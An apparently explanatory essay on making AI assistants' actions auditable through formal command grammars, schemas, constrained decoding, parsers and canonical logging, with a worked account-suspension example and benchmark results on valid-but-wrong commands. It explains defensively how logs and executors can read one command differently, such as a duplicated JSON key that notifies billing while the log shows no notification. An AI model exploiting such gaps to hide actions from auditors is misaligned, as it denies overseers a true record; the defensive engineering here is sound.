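# Auditing and reviewing AI-initiated actions through formal command interfaces

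## What a formal command interface is

A formal command interface is software that executes only instructions that fit a fixed, written set of rules. Databases have worked this way for decades, and the same approach is now used with AI assistants built on large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. These assistants can now suspend a customer's account, issue a refund or change a record. The argument for using a formal interface with an assistant is that if it can act only by writing commands in a small language, and ordinary software checks each command before executing it, people should be able to test what the assistant can do, review what it is about to do, and establish afterwards what it did.

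A language model only emits text, so another program has to carry out any action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes a contract between the two. The developer lists the available operations and the shape of their inputs. The model emits a structured request for one of them, known as a tool call. The developer's code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, where the model either makes another request or answers the user. OpenAI's developer documentation describes much the same loop in five steps. In both cases the model works from a description of the tool and the results that come back, and it need never see the tool's code. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers. This matters for auditing because the operation then runs at a different company from the one whose assistant requested it.

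A formal command interface is a strict kind of action interface. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how AI agents are built, defines the action interface as the part of the harness that maps model outputs to executable operations. Engineers use "harness" to mean all the code that runs between one model call and the next. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates authority as four separate parts of one system. The ordinary software that checks and executes commands for a formal command interface is the execution layer.

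### A language with one command in it

Take a rule from DBA Labs' *How to Safely Execute LLM Commands in Production Systems*, an article of April 2026 from a company that makes a Java library for building command interfaces:

```
SUSPEND USER username [ WITH REASON reason ] [ NOTIFY BILLING ] ;
```

Words in capitals must appear as they stand. Words in lower case mark values that the writer of the command fills in, and square brackets enclose parts that the writer may leave out. Once somebody has added which characters a username and a reason may contain, this one line is a complete formal grammar: a finite set of rules that settles, for any string whatever, whether it belongs to the language and how it is built up. With two optional parts, a command (a piece of text or structured data that asks a system to perform one defined operation) can take four shapes here. This string belongs to the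 language:

```
SUSPEND USER 'martin' WITH REASON 'chargeback risk' NOTIFY BILLING ;
```

This one does not:

```
SUSPEND USER 'martin' IMMEDIATELY WITH OVERRIDE ROOT ACCESS ;
```

The rule doesn't allow IMMEDIATELY in that position, so the software stops there, before running any code that touches accounts. This check doesn't depend on recognizing that root access is dangerous. The software would also stop if the word were PLEASE.

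The program that applies a grammar to a string is a parser. For a string that it accepts, it can also produce a parse tree, a structure that shows which part of the command plays which role:

```
suspend command
├── SUSPEND USER
├── username: 'martin'
├── reason clause
│   ├── WITH REASON
│   └── reason: 'chargeback risk'
├── billing clause: NOTIFY BILLING
└── ;
```

For auditing, the parse tree is more useful than a yes or no on whether the command is valid. If someone gave 'NOTIFY BILLING' as the quoted reason, the parser would place those words under the reason branch as plain text, and billing would not be notified. Software that only searched the string for those words would mistake them for an instruction.

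Most tool calling uses a schema instead of a grammar like the one DBA Labs uses. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a data object may have and their allowed types and values. With a schema, the same suspension would be a call to a function such as `suspend_user`, with the arguments `{"username": "martin", "reason": "chargeback risk", "notify_billing": true}`. In the strict mode that OpenAI recommends, the developer must forbid any field the schema does not list, and OpenAI's software allows the model to generate only output that fits the schema, which is called constrained decoding. OpenAI also accepts a developer's own grammar in place of a schema.

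An earlier DBA Labs article in the same series, *LLM Agents Should Never Execute Raw Commands*, lists JSON schema validation alongside pattern matching as a fragile way to check model output. This seems to overstate the difference between schemas and grammars. A schema that forbids unknown fields rejects an invented `immediately` field just as reliably as the grammar rejects the word, and both kinds of interface are formal in the sense that matters here. The grammar's advantage may be that its commands are easier to read.

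The underlying idea predates language models. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) traced many security flaws in common internet protocols to programs that parsed their input in an improvised way. They proposed treating a program's valid inputs as a formal language and putting a parser in front of the program that accepts only strings in that language. They also distinguished whether an input is well formed from whether it causes a valid change in the program's state once recognised. A parser settles only the first question, so much of the checking has to happen after parsing.

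### From the request to the effect

Suppose a support worker types: "Suspend Martin's account and notify billing." The model turns this into a candidate command. DBA Labs imagines a first attempt that reads SUSPEND USER 'martin' NOW AND NOTIFY BILLING PRIORITY HIGH, which any colleague would understand and which the parser refuses at the word NOW. If the execution layer sends the error back, the model can try again:

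```
SUSPEND USER 'martin' NOTIFY BILLING ;
```

This command parses. It would also parse with the reason 'chargeback risk', even though the support worker never mentioned a chargeback, and an invented reason would then go into the customer's file.

The software then performs typed binding, which copies the values from the parse tree into variables of definite types. The username becomes a string, the missing reason stays empty, and the billing clause becomes the value "true". In DBA Labs' Java version, the grammar rule and these variables are in the same file, so a developer who changes one can see the other. If a value cannot be converted, such as a word where the command needs a number, the command stops at this step. Binding cannot determine whether "martin" is a display name, a login name or an internal identifier, because all three are strings.

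The execution layer then has to check authorisation, that is, whether this principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the action happens, may suspend this account. A firm might write a policy rule, a machine-checkable condition on valid commands, that lets support staff suspend an account only if they supply a ticket number. The grammar above has no place for a ticket number, so either the harness would have to supply it or somebody would have to change the language. Zhu and Cai want to separate three decisions at this point: what the model proposes, what the harness permits under its policy, and what the service that owns the accounts finally authorises. They argue that a call with valid arguments can still be the wrong call, and that several calls, each permitted, can together do something that no one would have permitted.

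The interface then checks the current state of the system to confirm that the account exists and is not already suspended. That state can change before the command executes, so the check and the execution should happen close together. If the check passes, the execution layer calls the code that suspends the account. The model receives a confirmation or an error and reports it to the support worker in ordinary prose.

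DBA Labs lists four checks along this path (grammar, types, authorisation and preconditions) and acknowledges that safe execution requires more than correct syntax. Engineers at NVIDIA similarly acknowledge that a grammar for the text-search program grep limits what the model can write but does not prove that every command it allows is safe.

The last step of the example combines two effects, suspending an account and notifying billing, but DBA Labs' *Designing Deterministic Command DSLs* advises that one command should express one action. The article's example of bad design disables a user, resets a password and notifies billing in a single command, which it then splits into three. By the same standard, NOTIFY BILLING should be a separate command. If the suspension succeeds but the message to billing fails, a result of either "error" or "done" is misleading. The clause does make the side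 effect visible, which is another of the article's principles, so a reader of the command at least knows that billing should have been notified.

### The claim and what it rests on

People use "auditable" loosely for at least five activities, which require different things from the software. Testing means running good and bad commands against the interface before anyone relies on it, and comparing the results with what should happen. Review before execution means that a person looks at a proposed command while it can still be refused. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to refuse. Logging means recording events as they happen, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. Reconstruction means using such records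 to work out the sequence of events that led to an operation, from its beginning to its result, which is how the same glossary describes the function of an *audit trail*. An audit also involves judgement. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The paper calls a system auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible, so a system that logs a great deal may still not be auditable.

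The plainest case for formal interfaces comes from a vendor, DBA Labs, which writes that an instruction governed by a grammar "becomes testable, reviewable, and auditable as a formal interface." The article supports this with the suspension example and a list of benefits, but it offers no measurements and ends by recommending the company's own library. The claim may still be true, but others would have to show it. The article also uses "reviewable" in a narrow sense, to mean that developers can review the *allowed* actions during code review when the grammar changes. This benefit is modest but quite believable, since anybody can read through four shapes of command. Reviewing each command as the assistant proposes it is a separate task done by different people.

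*DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (Joshi, July 2026) makes an engineering case, independent of the vendor, for domain-specific languages (DSLs), which are small languages that express a narrow set of concepts in one field. A DSL allows far fewer ways to say the same thing than a general programming language does, so a few examples in the prompt are enough for a model to write it reliably. DSLs also tend to come with a deterministic validator, such as a parser, schema or compiler. The model can check its output with the validator and use the error messages to fix mistakes without human help. These messages can use the terms of the field, for example to report that the writer chose an action before choosing a client.

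Unmesh Joshi's main example is a language for testing databases that keep copies of the same data on several servers. In one scenario, Alice writes a value after Bob does, but a later reader still gets Bob's value because the clock on Bob's server runs ahead and the database keeps the write with the later timestamp. In ordinary Java, this scenario is hard to pick out from the code that advances the simulation and encodes text. In Joshi's language, each step names a client, what the client does and the expected result, so a reviewer can read it as the description of an experiment. Joshi also proposes that people keep and maintain the generated text and discard the prompt.

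This is good support for the view that small languages make model output easier to check and read, but it comes from experience and includes no error rates. The worked examples are also limited to slides and test scenarios. A bad scenario only means another run, while a bad suspension locks a customer out. Joshi also limits the claim: the language has to stay small, someone has to design and maintain it, and today's leading models have already seen plenty of the popular small languages in training. They have not seen a firm's private SUSPEND rule. No one in these examples needs permission to run a test, so the examples have little bearing on who may issue a command or who keeps the record.

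Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves that one agent design executes correctly and records every decision in an append-only ledger. The proof holds for "appropriate domains", and the guarantee depends on a good deal of human work before any command is issued. In the accompanying method, an expert must first define the concepts of the field, as Sterling does for healthcare billing compliance and the disclosure of security flaws.

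The general claim holds only if five things are all true. A grammar can help with some of them but cannot ensure all five.

1. Every effect passes through the interface. If the assistant can also open a command line or click its way through the administration website, a complete list of its SUSPEND commands is a list of some of what it did.
2. Each command has exactly one reading. DBA Labs promises as much for a grammar that software has compiled into a fixed structure. Where two programs, or a program and a person, can take the same string differently, the command that someone approved may not be the one that ran.
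3. People can know a valid command's effect in advance. The code behind NOTIFY BILLING might send one clerk an email or halt all of a customer's payments, and the grammar would look the same either way.
4. Something that the model cannot alter makes the record. Designers of operating systems have long demanded this sort of independence from the reference monitor, the component that decides which program may open which file: it has to run on every access, and the programs it governs must have no means of tampering with it.
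5. Reviewers understand what they read. Whoever approves SUSPEND USER 'martin' NOTIFY BILLING ; needs to know which Martin it is.

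## What checking a command against a grammar establishes

A record of commands is only useful if each command can be read in exactly one way, and a grammar is the usual way to ensure this. The software that runs the model can use the grammar to restrict what the model writes, or the execution layer can use it to check what the model has written. These two uses leave an auditor with very different evidence, though people easily treat them as a single safeguard because one grammar file may serve for both.

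### Restricting the model as it writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software draws one. Constrained decoding adds some work before the draw. Suppose the model has so far written:

```
SUSPEND USER 'martin'
```

A parser has followed the text token by token, and its current position in the grammar is the parser state. From here the grammar allows only WITH REASON, NOTIFY BILLING or the closing semicolon. The software collects the tokens that could begin one of these and sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step that engineers call masking. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and draws. With invented numbers:

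| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted by the grammar | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOW | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| NOTIFY | 0.30 | yes | 0.61 |
| ; | 0.15 | yes | 0.31 |
| WITH | 0.04 | yes | 0.08 |
| all others | 0.01 | no | 0 |

If M is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, each permitted token's probability becomes p(t) divided by the sum of p over M, which is 0.49 here. If the sampler draws NOTIFY, the parser advances and the next mask permits only BILLING.

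Real tokens rarely correspond to words, so the permitted set has to include any fragment from which a valid command can still follow. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) uses the example of a JSON object with one field, "value". An opening brace is valid as the first token but not after the model has written `{"val`. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how, for simple grammars, software can convert the schema into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and work out the permitted tokens for each state in advance. Each step then needs only a table lookup. OpenAI converts schemas into context-free grammars instead, because a finite automaton cannot represent data that nests to any depth.

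On OpenAI's own 2024 test of complex schemas, training alone brought a model to 93% conformity, and masking brought it to 100%. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the errors masking prevents. When a model without the mask is asked for a city, a number of days and a temperature unit, it leaves out quotation marks and adds a stray comma, so the grammar rejects the result.

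The table above is uncomfortable for an auditor because the model put half its probability on NOW. After masking, the software drew from the remaining options, with no check on whether the language could express what the user wanted. In a developer guide to GPT-5, OpenAI asks the model for the five most recent orders *per customer*, through a tool whose grammar cannot express "per customer". The model writes a valid query for the five most recent orders overall. OpenAI presents this as a success because the query uses the right dialect of the database language SQL. The model could perhaps have declined to use the tool and explained the problem in prose, but the grammar gave it no way to report the problem inside the command.

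Without the mask, the model might have written a query that the parser rejected, and the rejection would have shown that something was wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, reports that constraints do harm when they "convert visible format failures into valid wrong decisions". Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared asking for JSON with enforcing a JSON grammar on school mathematics problems. Enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 80.5% to 55.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. Both are small open models, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading systems, but the difference between them is a reason for a firm to measure the effect on the model it uses.

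### What providers promise

Anthropic offers a strict mode for tool calls much like OpenAI's, and AWS's *Structured output* describes the same option on Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI's *Function calling* also describes custom tools, for which the model writes plain text instead of JSON and the developer can supply either a regular expression, which is a compact pattern for strings, or a grammar in a notation called Lark. In Lark the suspension rule could look like this:

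```
start: "SUSPEND USER " QUOTED reason? billing? " ;"
reason: " WITH REASON " QUOTED
billing: " NOTIFY BILLING"
QUOTED: /'[^'\n]{1,80}'/
```

The question marks make a part optional, and the last line defines a quoted value as up to 80 characters, none of them a quotation mark or a line break. The same language fits into one regular expression:

```
^SUSPEND USER '[^'\n]{1,80}'( WITH REASON '[^'\n]{1,80}')?( NOTIFY BILLING)? ;$
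```

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* tells developers there is "No need to validate and retry tool calls", and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* makes nearly the same promise about its responses. Both companies document exceptions, so this is poor advice for anyone who may later have to show what a system accepted, though it is fair for developers who want to avoid writing retry loops.

The output may not fit the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit partway through. These exceptions are easy to detect because the response carries a marker that shows the reason. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a less obvious exception. When a schema lists the allowed values of a field, the model may return one with different capitalisation, such as "Conversation Topic 3" for "Conversation topic 3". This can also happen in strict tool calls, and the response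 completes normally, without an error.

Schemas are also limited in what they can express. Anthropic rejects schemas that set minimum or maximum values for numbers or length limits for strings, so a firm that wants to cap refunds at 100 dollars has to check the amount elsewhere. For a small range, the schema can list every allowed integer, as Anthropic's flight-booking example does for 1 to 10. Databricks' *Structured outputs* states that its model services do not enforce length and size limits on objects and arrays. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) reports that Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding frameworks on over ten thousand real schemas and found that support for schema features varied substantially. Converting a schema to a grammar can also fail. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that its conversion script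 produced no valid grammar for some schemas.

A developer can also lose strict mode unintentionally. If the developer omits the setting, OpenAI's newer Responses API tries to convert the schema into a strict one and falls back to "best-effort" calling if it can't. The response then shows `strict: false`, but the developer has to check for it. The older Chat Completions API is non-strict by default. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and suggests reserving strict mode for the important ones when a set of schemas becomes too complex. An assistant with sixty tools may well use strict mode for only some of them.

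Schema enforcement can also malfunction. In May 2026, a developer's post on OpenAI's community forum, *Responses API*, reported malformed JSON in about 3 or 4 of 20 runs despite a strict schema. Each broken response had the status "completed". These failures occurred when the model also searched files and the web; the developer saw none in 20 runs without tools. This is one person's account of text answers, not tool-call arguments, and the samples are small. The developer's remedy was to parse every response locally and retry on failure, a step the documentation presents as unnecessary.

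### Checking the finished command

At the execution layer, the parser checks the whole command after the model has stopped writing. The check is the same regardless of whether a mask was on, which model wrote the text, or whether a person edited it afterwards.

An auditor can rely on this check because it can be repeated. Anyone with the command and the version of the grammar in force at the time can run the parser again next year and get the same answer. Repeating the masking would require the provider's exact model, tokenizer and decoding software. *The Constraint Tax* found that one small model's accuracy differed between two serving programs, and recommends that benchmark reports fix all these components along with the hardware. A customer of a commercial provider usually controls only the schema. Masking also leaves no record in the finished command that NOW was the most likely next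 word, whereas an execution layer that refuses a command can log the refusal.

So it seems sensible to use both constrained decoding and a parser at the execution layer, with constrained decoding serving to reduce refusals. Auditors should rely on the parser to establish whether the system ran only valid commands.

Sassaman and colleagues, whose programme is known as language-theoretic security, insist that a program should fully recognise its input before it processes any of it. An execution layer that acts as it reads might get as far as SUSPEND USER 'martin', suspend the account, then reach the word IMMEDIATELY and stop with an error. The log would show a rejected command, but Martin would be unable to log in. This mistake is easier to make than it sounds, because OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers receive a tool call's arguments piece by piece while the model is still producing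 them. A progress display can use these partial arguments, but nothing should act on them until the whole call has arrived and parsed.

The required semicolon at the end of the command lets the parser reject a command that was cut off. Suppose the model is generating a command to suspend Martin and notify billing, but reaches its length limit just after the username. The fragment fails to parse because the semicolon is missing. If the grammar didn't require one, the fragment would be a valid command to suspend Martin without notifying anyone. The closing brace in a JSON call provides the same protection.

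### What a grammar lets an auditor prove

Besides checking individual strings against a grammar, an auditor would like to use it to learn about *all* the commands an interface could accept, including those nobody has issued yet. How much the auditor can learn depends greatly on the kind of grammar.

A regular language is one that a finite automaton can recognise or, equivalently, that a plain regular expression can describe. The suspension rule is regular, as the one-line pattern above shows. A context-free language also needs a stack, a memory that the machine can add to and remove from only at the top. The stack lets a parser match brackets nested to any depth, as in JSON. A context-free language is *deterministic* if a parser can read it from left to right with only one possible step at each point, and designers of programming languages usually aim for this kind. Unrestricted grammars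 are the most general, and they are called Turing-complete because their rules can carry out any computation that a computer can.

The table shows for which questions a procedure exists that always finishes with the right answer. Theorists call such a question decidable.

| Kind of language | Is this string valid? (membership) | Is there any valid string at all? (emptiness) | Do two grammars accept the same strings? (equivalence) | Does the new grammar accept only what the old one did? (containment) |
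|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deterministic context-free | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Context-free in general | yes | yes | no | no |
| Unrestricted | no | no | no | no |

Emptiness looks like an idle question, since nobody deploys an interface with no commands. Its use comes from combining languages. To find out whether the assistant could ever notify billing without giving a reason, an auditor describes all strings that contain the billing clause but no reason clause, intersects that set with the grammar, and asks whether anything is left. For regular and context-free languages alike, software can answer this and produce an example. In the suspension language something is left, and the shortest examples look like this:

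```
SUSPEND USER 'a' NOTIFY BILLING ;
```

If the firm's policy requires a reason whenever billing is notified of a suspension, the auditor has found the gap without reading any log entries.

When a grammar changes, a containment check shows whether the new version allows any command the old one didn't. An equivalence check shows whether two grammars accept the same commands, for example whether the program that reads the logs accepts the same commands as the program that executes them. For regular languages, software can run the two automata side by side and look for a reachable pair of states in which one accepts and the other doesn't. The search always ends because there are finitely many pairs. This argument fails for context-free languages in general, because their automata use a stack that can grow without limit. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that equivalence is decidable for deterministic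 context-free languages, which had been an open question for decades. No procedure can decide equivalence for all context-free grammars.

Sassaman and colleagues conclude from this that an input language should be no more powerful than the task needs, and that programs should not exchange data in a language for which nobody can establish that their parsers agree. "Undecidable" means that no method works for every pair of grammars, but some pairs can still be compared, and for a language with four shapes of command a person can do it quickly by hand. Command languages tend to grow, however, and people who add conditions inside conditions can make the language non-regular without intending to.

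Anthropic does not accept recursive schemas, in which an object may contain further objects of its own kind, while OpenAI does and treats this as an advantage. Without recursion, a schema nests only to a fixed depth, so the set of valid calls is regular and every question in the table can be answered. For an interface that suspends accounts and issues refunds, giving up recursion to get those answers seems worthwhile.

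A Python program is easy to parse, but no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do when it runs. A command language has the same problem once its commands can loop and store intermediate results, however simple its grammar is. There may then be no mechanical way to tell whether a given command will ever notify billing.

### One string, two readings

So far "accepts the same strings" has stood in for "reads them in the same way", and the two are not equivalent. Suppose two programmers write patterns for the quoted values in the suspension command, and both want to allow any character. One writes `'.*'`, which takes the longest stretch it can. The other writes `'.*?'`, which takes the shortest. Both programs then receive:

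```
SUSPEND USER 'martin' WITH REASON 'chargeback risk' NOTIFY BILLING ;
```

The program with the short match finds a user called `martin` and a reason. The program with the long match reads on to the last quotation mark and finds a user called `martin' WITH REASON 'chargeback risk` and no reason. The two patterns accept exactly the same set of strings, including this one, so a test of equivalence would report no difference.

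The grammar is at fault because it is ambiguous. It allows more than one parse tree for the same string, and each program chooses between them in its own way. The version given earlier avoids this by not allowing a quotation mark inside a quoted value. The problem can arise in practice with OpenAI's custom tools, which do not support the shortest-match notation. OpenAI warns that its software splits text into basic units by longest match before it applies any grammar rule. A developer who copies a working pattern from the execution layer and deletes the unsupported question mark therefore changes how the command is parsed, but not which commands are valid.

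No procedure can determine for every context-free grammar whether it is ambiguous. Deterministic grammars are always unambiguous, which is another reason to prefer them. Standard parser generators for these grammars warn the developer when two rules conflict.

An unambiguous grammar is still not enough if the record and the action come from different parsers. Sassaman and colleagues discuss this for X.509, the format of the certificates by which websites prove their identity, where different programs could read one certificate as naming different sites. A harmless version fits in a single tool call:

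```
{"username": "martin", "notify_billing": false, "notify_billing": true}
```

A JSON command might contain the key `notify_billing` twice, first set to false and then to true. RFC 8259, the JSON standard, recommends unique names within an object but doesn't require them, and it warns that software receiving repeated names behaves unpredictably. Python's standard parser keeps the last value, while a simple logging program that stops at the first match records the first. If the execution layer uses Python's parser, billing receives a message but the log shows that none was requested, even though neither program malfunctioned. An investigator who has only the log will wrongly conclude that no message was requested and will see no sign that anything is missing.

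A schema may not catch a duplicated field, even if it forbids unknown fields, because validators normally examine the data after a parser has read it and dropped one of the two entries. Strict decoding at the provider would probably prevent duplicates, since Anthropic describes its output as following a fixed order of fields, but commands can also come from scripts, tests or a colleague's correction. Which entries survive also depends on how the database stores them. In PostgreSQL, a `json` column keeps the original text with both entries, while a `jsonb` column keeps only the last.

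### One spelling for each command

The remedy has two parts. The execution layer should refuse objects with repeated keys, because any rule for picking a winner means guessing what the model meant. For everything it accepts, it should parse once and then write the command out again from the parse tree in canonical form, the single standard spelling to which all equivalent spellings reduce. Suppose the model tries again and sends one value for the key. The result is:

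```
{"notify_billing":true,"username":"martin"}
```

This canonical text, rather than the model's original, then goes to the person who approves the command, to the log and to the code that executes it. Each may still use its own parser, but the text no longer contains anything they could parse differently. RFC 8785, a published scheme for canonical JSON, sorts keys, removes optional spaces, fixes how numbers are written and excludes duplicate keys. For a written command language, the equivalent is a small routine that prints keywords in capitals with single spaces. Developers can test the routine by parsing its output and checking that this produces the same tree.

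Canonical form also makes records comparable. Two identical suspensions become identical strings, so software can count them or confirm that the command that ran matches the approved command character for character. Without canonical form, the stray capitalisation that Anthropic warns about would make one value appear as two in every report.

General schemes do not cover everything, so a firm has to add its own rules. OpenAI's strict mode requires every field to be present, so a suspension without a reason arrives with `"reason": null`. Anthropic allows optional fields, so the same suspension may arrive without a `reason` field. RFC 8785 treats these as different objects, and the firm must decide which one is standard. RFC 8785 also leaves accented letters unchanged, although Unicode, the standard for encoding text, has two ways of writing é that look the same on screen. Parsing can also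 change numbers. JavaScript reads the account number 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992 because its ordinary number type cannot hold that exact value, while Python reads it correctly. Account numbers should therefore be sent as quoted strings, because every parser keeps the digits in a string unchanged.

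## Commands that are valid but wrong

Suppose a firm has two customers named Martin. Martin Keller, who pays on time, logs in as `martin`. Martin Berg, who logs in as `mberg`, has disputed three charges this month. A support worker with Berg's file open asks the assistant to suspend Martin's account over the chargeback risk, and the assistant writes:

```
SUSPEND USER 'martin' WITH REASON 'chargeback risk' ;
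```

The grammar allows only one reading of this command, which is already in canonical form. The support worker is authorised to suspend either customer, and the account exists and is active, so the execution layer runs the command and locks Keller out. An auditor who later reads the record will find a valid, authorised command with a plausible reason. To see the mistake, the auditor would have to know what the support worker asked for.

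A command's validity would still be decent evidence of intent if models rarely wrote valid commands that nobody wanted. Several researchers have measured how often models write such commands.

### Ordering from a small menu

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) presents OrderBench, a benchmark set in an imaginary restaurant. The menu has seven items, each with its sizes, permitted additions and removals, allergens and dietary labels. The benchmark has 300 customer requests, 30 in each of ten categories, which range from simple orders to allergen conflicts and dishes the restaurant doesn't sell. The model has to turn each request into a JSON object with a status ("accepted", "needs_clarification" or "rejected_safety"), a list of items, the customer's constraints, a clarifying question and reasons. Li generated the requests and the correct answers from handwritten templates, without using a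 model.

Four open models each handled all 300 requests twice, for a total of 2,400 calls. The prompt included the schema as text both times, but the provider enforced it in only one of the two runs.

Li counts an accepted order as a semantic success only if the object has the right status, matches every item in product, quantity, size, additions, removals and special instructions, and preserves the customer's allergies and dietary constraints exactly. If the restaurant should not accept the order, the model must choose the right status, leave the item list empty and still record the constraints. An unsafe acceptance is an accepted order that must not go to the kitchen because it conflicts with an allergy or dietary constraint or includes something the restaurant does not offer.

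| Model | Schema enforced? | Schema-valid | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | no | 100.0% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | yes | 100.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | no | 100.0% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 100.0% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 100.0% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | no | 91.7% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
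| Gemma-2-2B | yes | 100.0% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

With the schema enforced, every object from every model was valid, but semantic success ranged from 2.0% to 81.3%. Enforcement cut unsafe acceptances by 5 points for Llama and about 3 for Gemma, differences that chance is unlikely to explain. It made no measurable difference to semantic success for the two models that already wrote valid objects.

Li's totals imply that even with the schema enforced, Gemma accepted at least 117 of the 120 orders it should have refused or queried. GPT-OSS scored 81.3% but chose the right status in 98.7% of cases, so most of its failures must be wrong details, such as a constraint it recorded inexactly in an order it rightly held back. Even leaving out a default size counts as a failure.

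For an auditor, the worst errors are probably those that produce ordinary-looking commands. One customer asked for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", and Qwen3 ordered two with avocado. Many customers will want that order, so a later check against the menu would not stop it.

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind the frontier of December 2026, so the percentages should not be read as estimates for a current assistant. Li also warns against applying them to any real restaurant.

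### Whether better models close the gap

The nearest equivalent for newer models tests data extraction rather than commands. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and checked every value in the answers. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, followed the schema 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of values right, but only 46.9% of its answers were entirely correct. The scoring is also strict, and counts "United States" as wrong where the expected answer is "American". They also switched off the models' reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, which may have lowered the scores. Scores were much lower on long inputs such as meeting transcripts, where the best model got 23.7% of values right. This is worrying for an assistant that has to work out from a long support thread which Martin people are discussing.

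Verma tested tool calls on small open models, using requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote well-formed calls every time, and enforcing a schema left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%, respectively. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised the share of well-formed calls from 84.5% to 100% and accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks the gain probably came from calls that already had the right content but that the parser couldn't read.

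This seems natural, since a schema repairs only format and can't help once the format is valid. *The Constraint Tax* adds that retrying after a parser error helps with malformed output but not with a wrong answer that passes. In that case the parser reports no error, so the model doesn't get a second try.

The same gap appears in richer formal languages. In automated planning, a person describes a starting situation and a goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language, and a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. The Planetarium benchmark tests whether language models can translate English into such descriptions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations were semantically correct, and describes syntactic validity in this kind of translation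 as high. If a description leaves out one of the goals, the planner may find a correct plan for the wrong problem, and a proof that the plan works will apply only to that problem. Planetarium dates from 2024, so current models would very likely score higher. The review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

### The same operations under a different schema

How often a model writes the wrong command also depends on how the developer lays out the tools. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this schema bias. Liu, Tan and colleagues expressed 168 operations in 32 equivalent ways. One version combines all the operations of a field into a single tool, with an argument that selects among them. Another splits a tool into several according to the value of an argument. Others spread one operation over several calls. Software translated each call back into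 the original operation, so the tasks and the possible effects stayed the same.

Across 2,748 tasks and eleven models, success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on the schema. For two closed models, including OpenAI's recent gpt-6-luna, success rates differed by 32 points between equivalent schemas. Fully merging the tools lowered the nine open models' success rates by a median of 19 points, whereas splitting the tools lowered them only slightly.

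Some failures were also easier to see than others. With merged tools, models mostly got stuck after writing calls that the schema did not allow. The software rejected those calls, so a log would show the errors. When models first had to look up a tool's argument names, they typically failed by calling the right function with the wrong values, which runs without any error.

In one version, which seems especially relevant to firms that expect audits, the model opens a transaction, writes the arguments one call at a time and then commits. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually adopt such protocols for reasons like validation or auditability. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77% of tasks with the original schema and 28% with this one. Only the newest generation of open models performed well with it. A firm that adds steps to make its records more orderly should therefore check that those steps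 haven't made the commands worse.

### When the model has no way to ask

A careful assistant would ask which Martin the support worker meant, but it can't ask in the suspension language, because every sentence in that language is an order to suspend somebody.

Constrained decoding masks the question, as it masked NOW in the earlier example, so the model has to name one of the two customers even if it was most likely to ask. The support worker sees an ordinary command and no sign that the model was unsure. A developer who leaves decoding unconstrained but retries until something parses will get much the same result.

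In ordinary tool calling, the model can usually answer in prose instead of calling a tool. Developers remove that option when they require a tool call on every turn or make a command the only permitted form of reply. Verma also gave the models requests for which no available function was suitable. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of these cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in 46.0%. All three figures would be zero if the interface required a command.

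The obvious repair is to add harmless commands to the language:

```
ASK 'Do you mean Martin Keller or Martin Berg?' ;
NO ACTION REASON 'no account matches the request' ;
```

Commands for asking a question or refusing don't change any account, and they record the model's doubts in the same form as its actions. They help only if the model uses them, though. OrderBench offered one status for asking and another for refusing, but Gemma still accepted nearly every order it was supposed to stop.

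### How far a tighter grammar helps

A language designer might object that the suspension grammar is sloppy, because it accepts any quoted text as a username. The developer could generate that part of the grammar from the accounts database instead:

```
username: "'martin'" | "'mberg'" | "'slopez'"
```

Now the model cannot suspend a customer who doesn't exist. Narrower types have a similar effect. A refund rule can require a whole number of dollars, and a fixed list of reasons prevents the model from making up its own.

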